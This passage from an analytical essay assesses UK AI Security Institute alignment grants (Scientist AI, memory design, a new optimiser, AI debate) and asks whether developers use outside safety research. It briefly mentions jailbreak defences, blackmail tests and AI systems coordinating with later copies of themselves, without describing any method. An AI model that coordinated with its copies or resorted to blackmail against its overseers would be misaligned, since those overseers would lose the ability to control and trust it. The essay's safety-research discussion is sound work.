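LawZero's Scientist AI has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow. A further component tracks where web data came from and how far to trust it, which should help the system separate fact from opinion. If the design works, it would support a safety case claiming that the checking component has no aims of its own. The debate case contains no such claim, and a developer that trains ordinary agents could not use the result without adopting the design, though it might still be able to use the source tracking. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also hope that someone will combine debate with the probabilistic approach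 behind Scientist AI.

The project led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is more relevant to the debate case than the announcement suggests. They plan to study "memory design", since developers can build AI systems to remember or deliberately forget. Resetting the data centre after each run, as in the debate sketch, is a crude form of memory design. A theory of when forgetting prevents a system from coordinating with its later copies would address the gap about independent errors. But the economists might never work on that question unless someone tells them a safety case depends on it.

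At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. With current optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Theirs follows a known probability distribution, and they will test it at a larger scale and try to steer training towards aligned solutions. This could help fill the blank box under the sketch's claim about training, which concerns where training levels off. However, the results would apply only to models trained with the new optimiser, so a developer would have to accept any loss of speed or performance to use them as evidence.

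All three projects might produce excellent research, and two could plausibly support a claim in the sketch. Sponsors may have discussed this link with the winners when they worked on each project's theory of change, but the announcement does not include it. If the announcement had one more sentence per award, naming the claim the project might support, the institute could check in two years whether the project had supported it.

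### The case for breadth

UK AISI would probably reply that it never meant to fund only listed problems. It invited any project that addressed one of two broad challenges: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, and designing systems that do not attempt them. It also says the level of detail in each part of the agenda mostly reflects what its staff and collaborators had worked on so far. On that view, a low match between the funded projects and the list is partly due to the list's uneven detail.

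Funding a range of approaches also reduces the risk that every project fails for the same reason. If developers had a one in five chance of ever adopting debate, a fund that spent everything on debate would have a four in five chance of wasting most of its money. If it split the money among ten unrelated approaches with the same odds, the chance that developers would adopt none of them would be about one in nine. Some of the most useful results also answer questions that nobody had asked, as the fellows' work on subliminal learning did.

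The progress on obfuscated arguments supports part of this defence. Fractional block sensitivity, the idea that made the new protocol possible, comes from query complexity, the study of how many times an algorithm must query its input. The idea was not designed for AI, and only a specialist would have recognised it. Specialists could do so because the debate researchers had given them an exact definition of stability to compare it with. This supports recruiting people from many fields to work on precisely stated problems, which is a narrower policy than funding whatever many fields propose.

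Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist who advises the UK AI Security Institute on the project, gives another reason to involve theorists. She argues that provable guarantees suit situations where a solution must be "robust to optimization pressure", such as when a capable system is in effect searching for weaknesses in the solution. A test covers only the weaknesses testers thought of. This is a good reason to want proofs, but they need testing too, as the error in the first debate theorem shows.

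A reasonable compromise would be to reserve part of a fund for named gaps, judge that part by whether the gaps close, and give the rest to the most promising ideas. Funders can fairly ask a project that promised to fill a specific gap whether it changed a safety case within two years, but applying that test to speculative projects would rule out most of the worthwhile ones.

### Have developers used the results?

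There are few clear examples of developers using outsiders' work, and only some appear in the developers' safety documents. Of the five here, three came from fellowships and none from an open grant round. Fellows contributed to Petri, the blackmail tests and a defence against jailbreaks. Bounty contestants supplied evidence about Anthropic's classifiers, and OpenAI adopted about half of METR's recommendations on gpt-oss-120b.

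There appears to be no published count of how often system cards and risk reports cite outside work as evidence, or of how often that work changed a decision, and five examples don't establish either. Nobody appears to have measured whether the Alignment Project, the Challenge Fund or the fellowships have made any deployed system safer.

A useful count would have to separate papers that developers cite as background, for a method, and as evidence for a claim. To identify the last kind, a reviewer could remove the outside result and check whether the developer would have to weaken its conclusion. If not, the safety case doesn't depend on that result. Outsiders could do this for published system cards, but only the developer or an embedded evaluator could do it for confidential ones.

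Grants are only beginning to produce countable results. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) acknowledges grants from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. Midtraining is a stage between a model's general training and its later fine-tuning. The paper cites posts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's alignment blogs, so it concerns something developers care about. If a developer's safety documents come to rely on the paper, both funders will be able to claim some credit, but neither will know whether the work would have happened without its money.

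The institute could estimate that for the Alignment Project as a whole by comparing what the 60 winners and the 41 unfunded finalists had done after two years. Some finalists will have found other funding, and their work would help show how much the grants caused. The panel presumably preferred the better proposals, which would bias the comparison, and only large effects would be detectable. If 20% of winners and 5% of finalists produced something that a safety case used, the difference would have only about a 60% chance of being statistically significant. Even so, the comparison would take little more than 101 emails and some reading.
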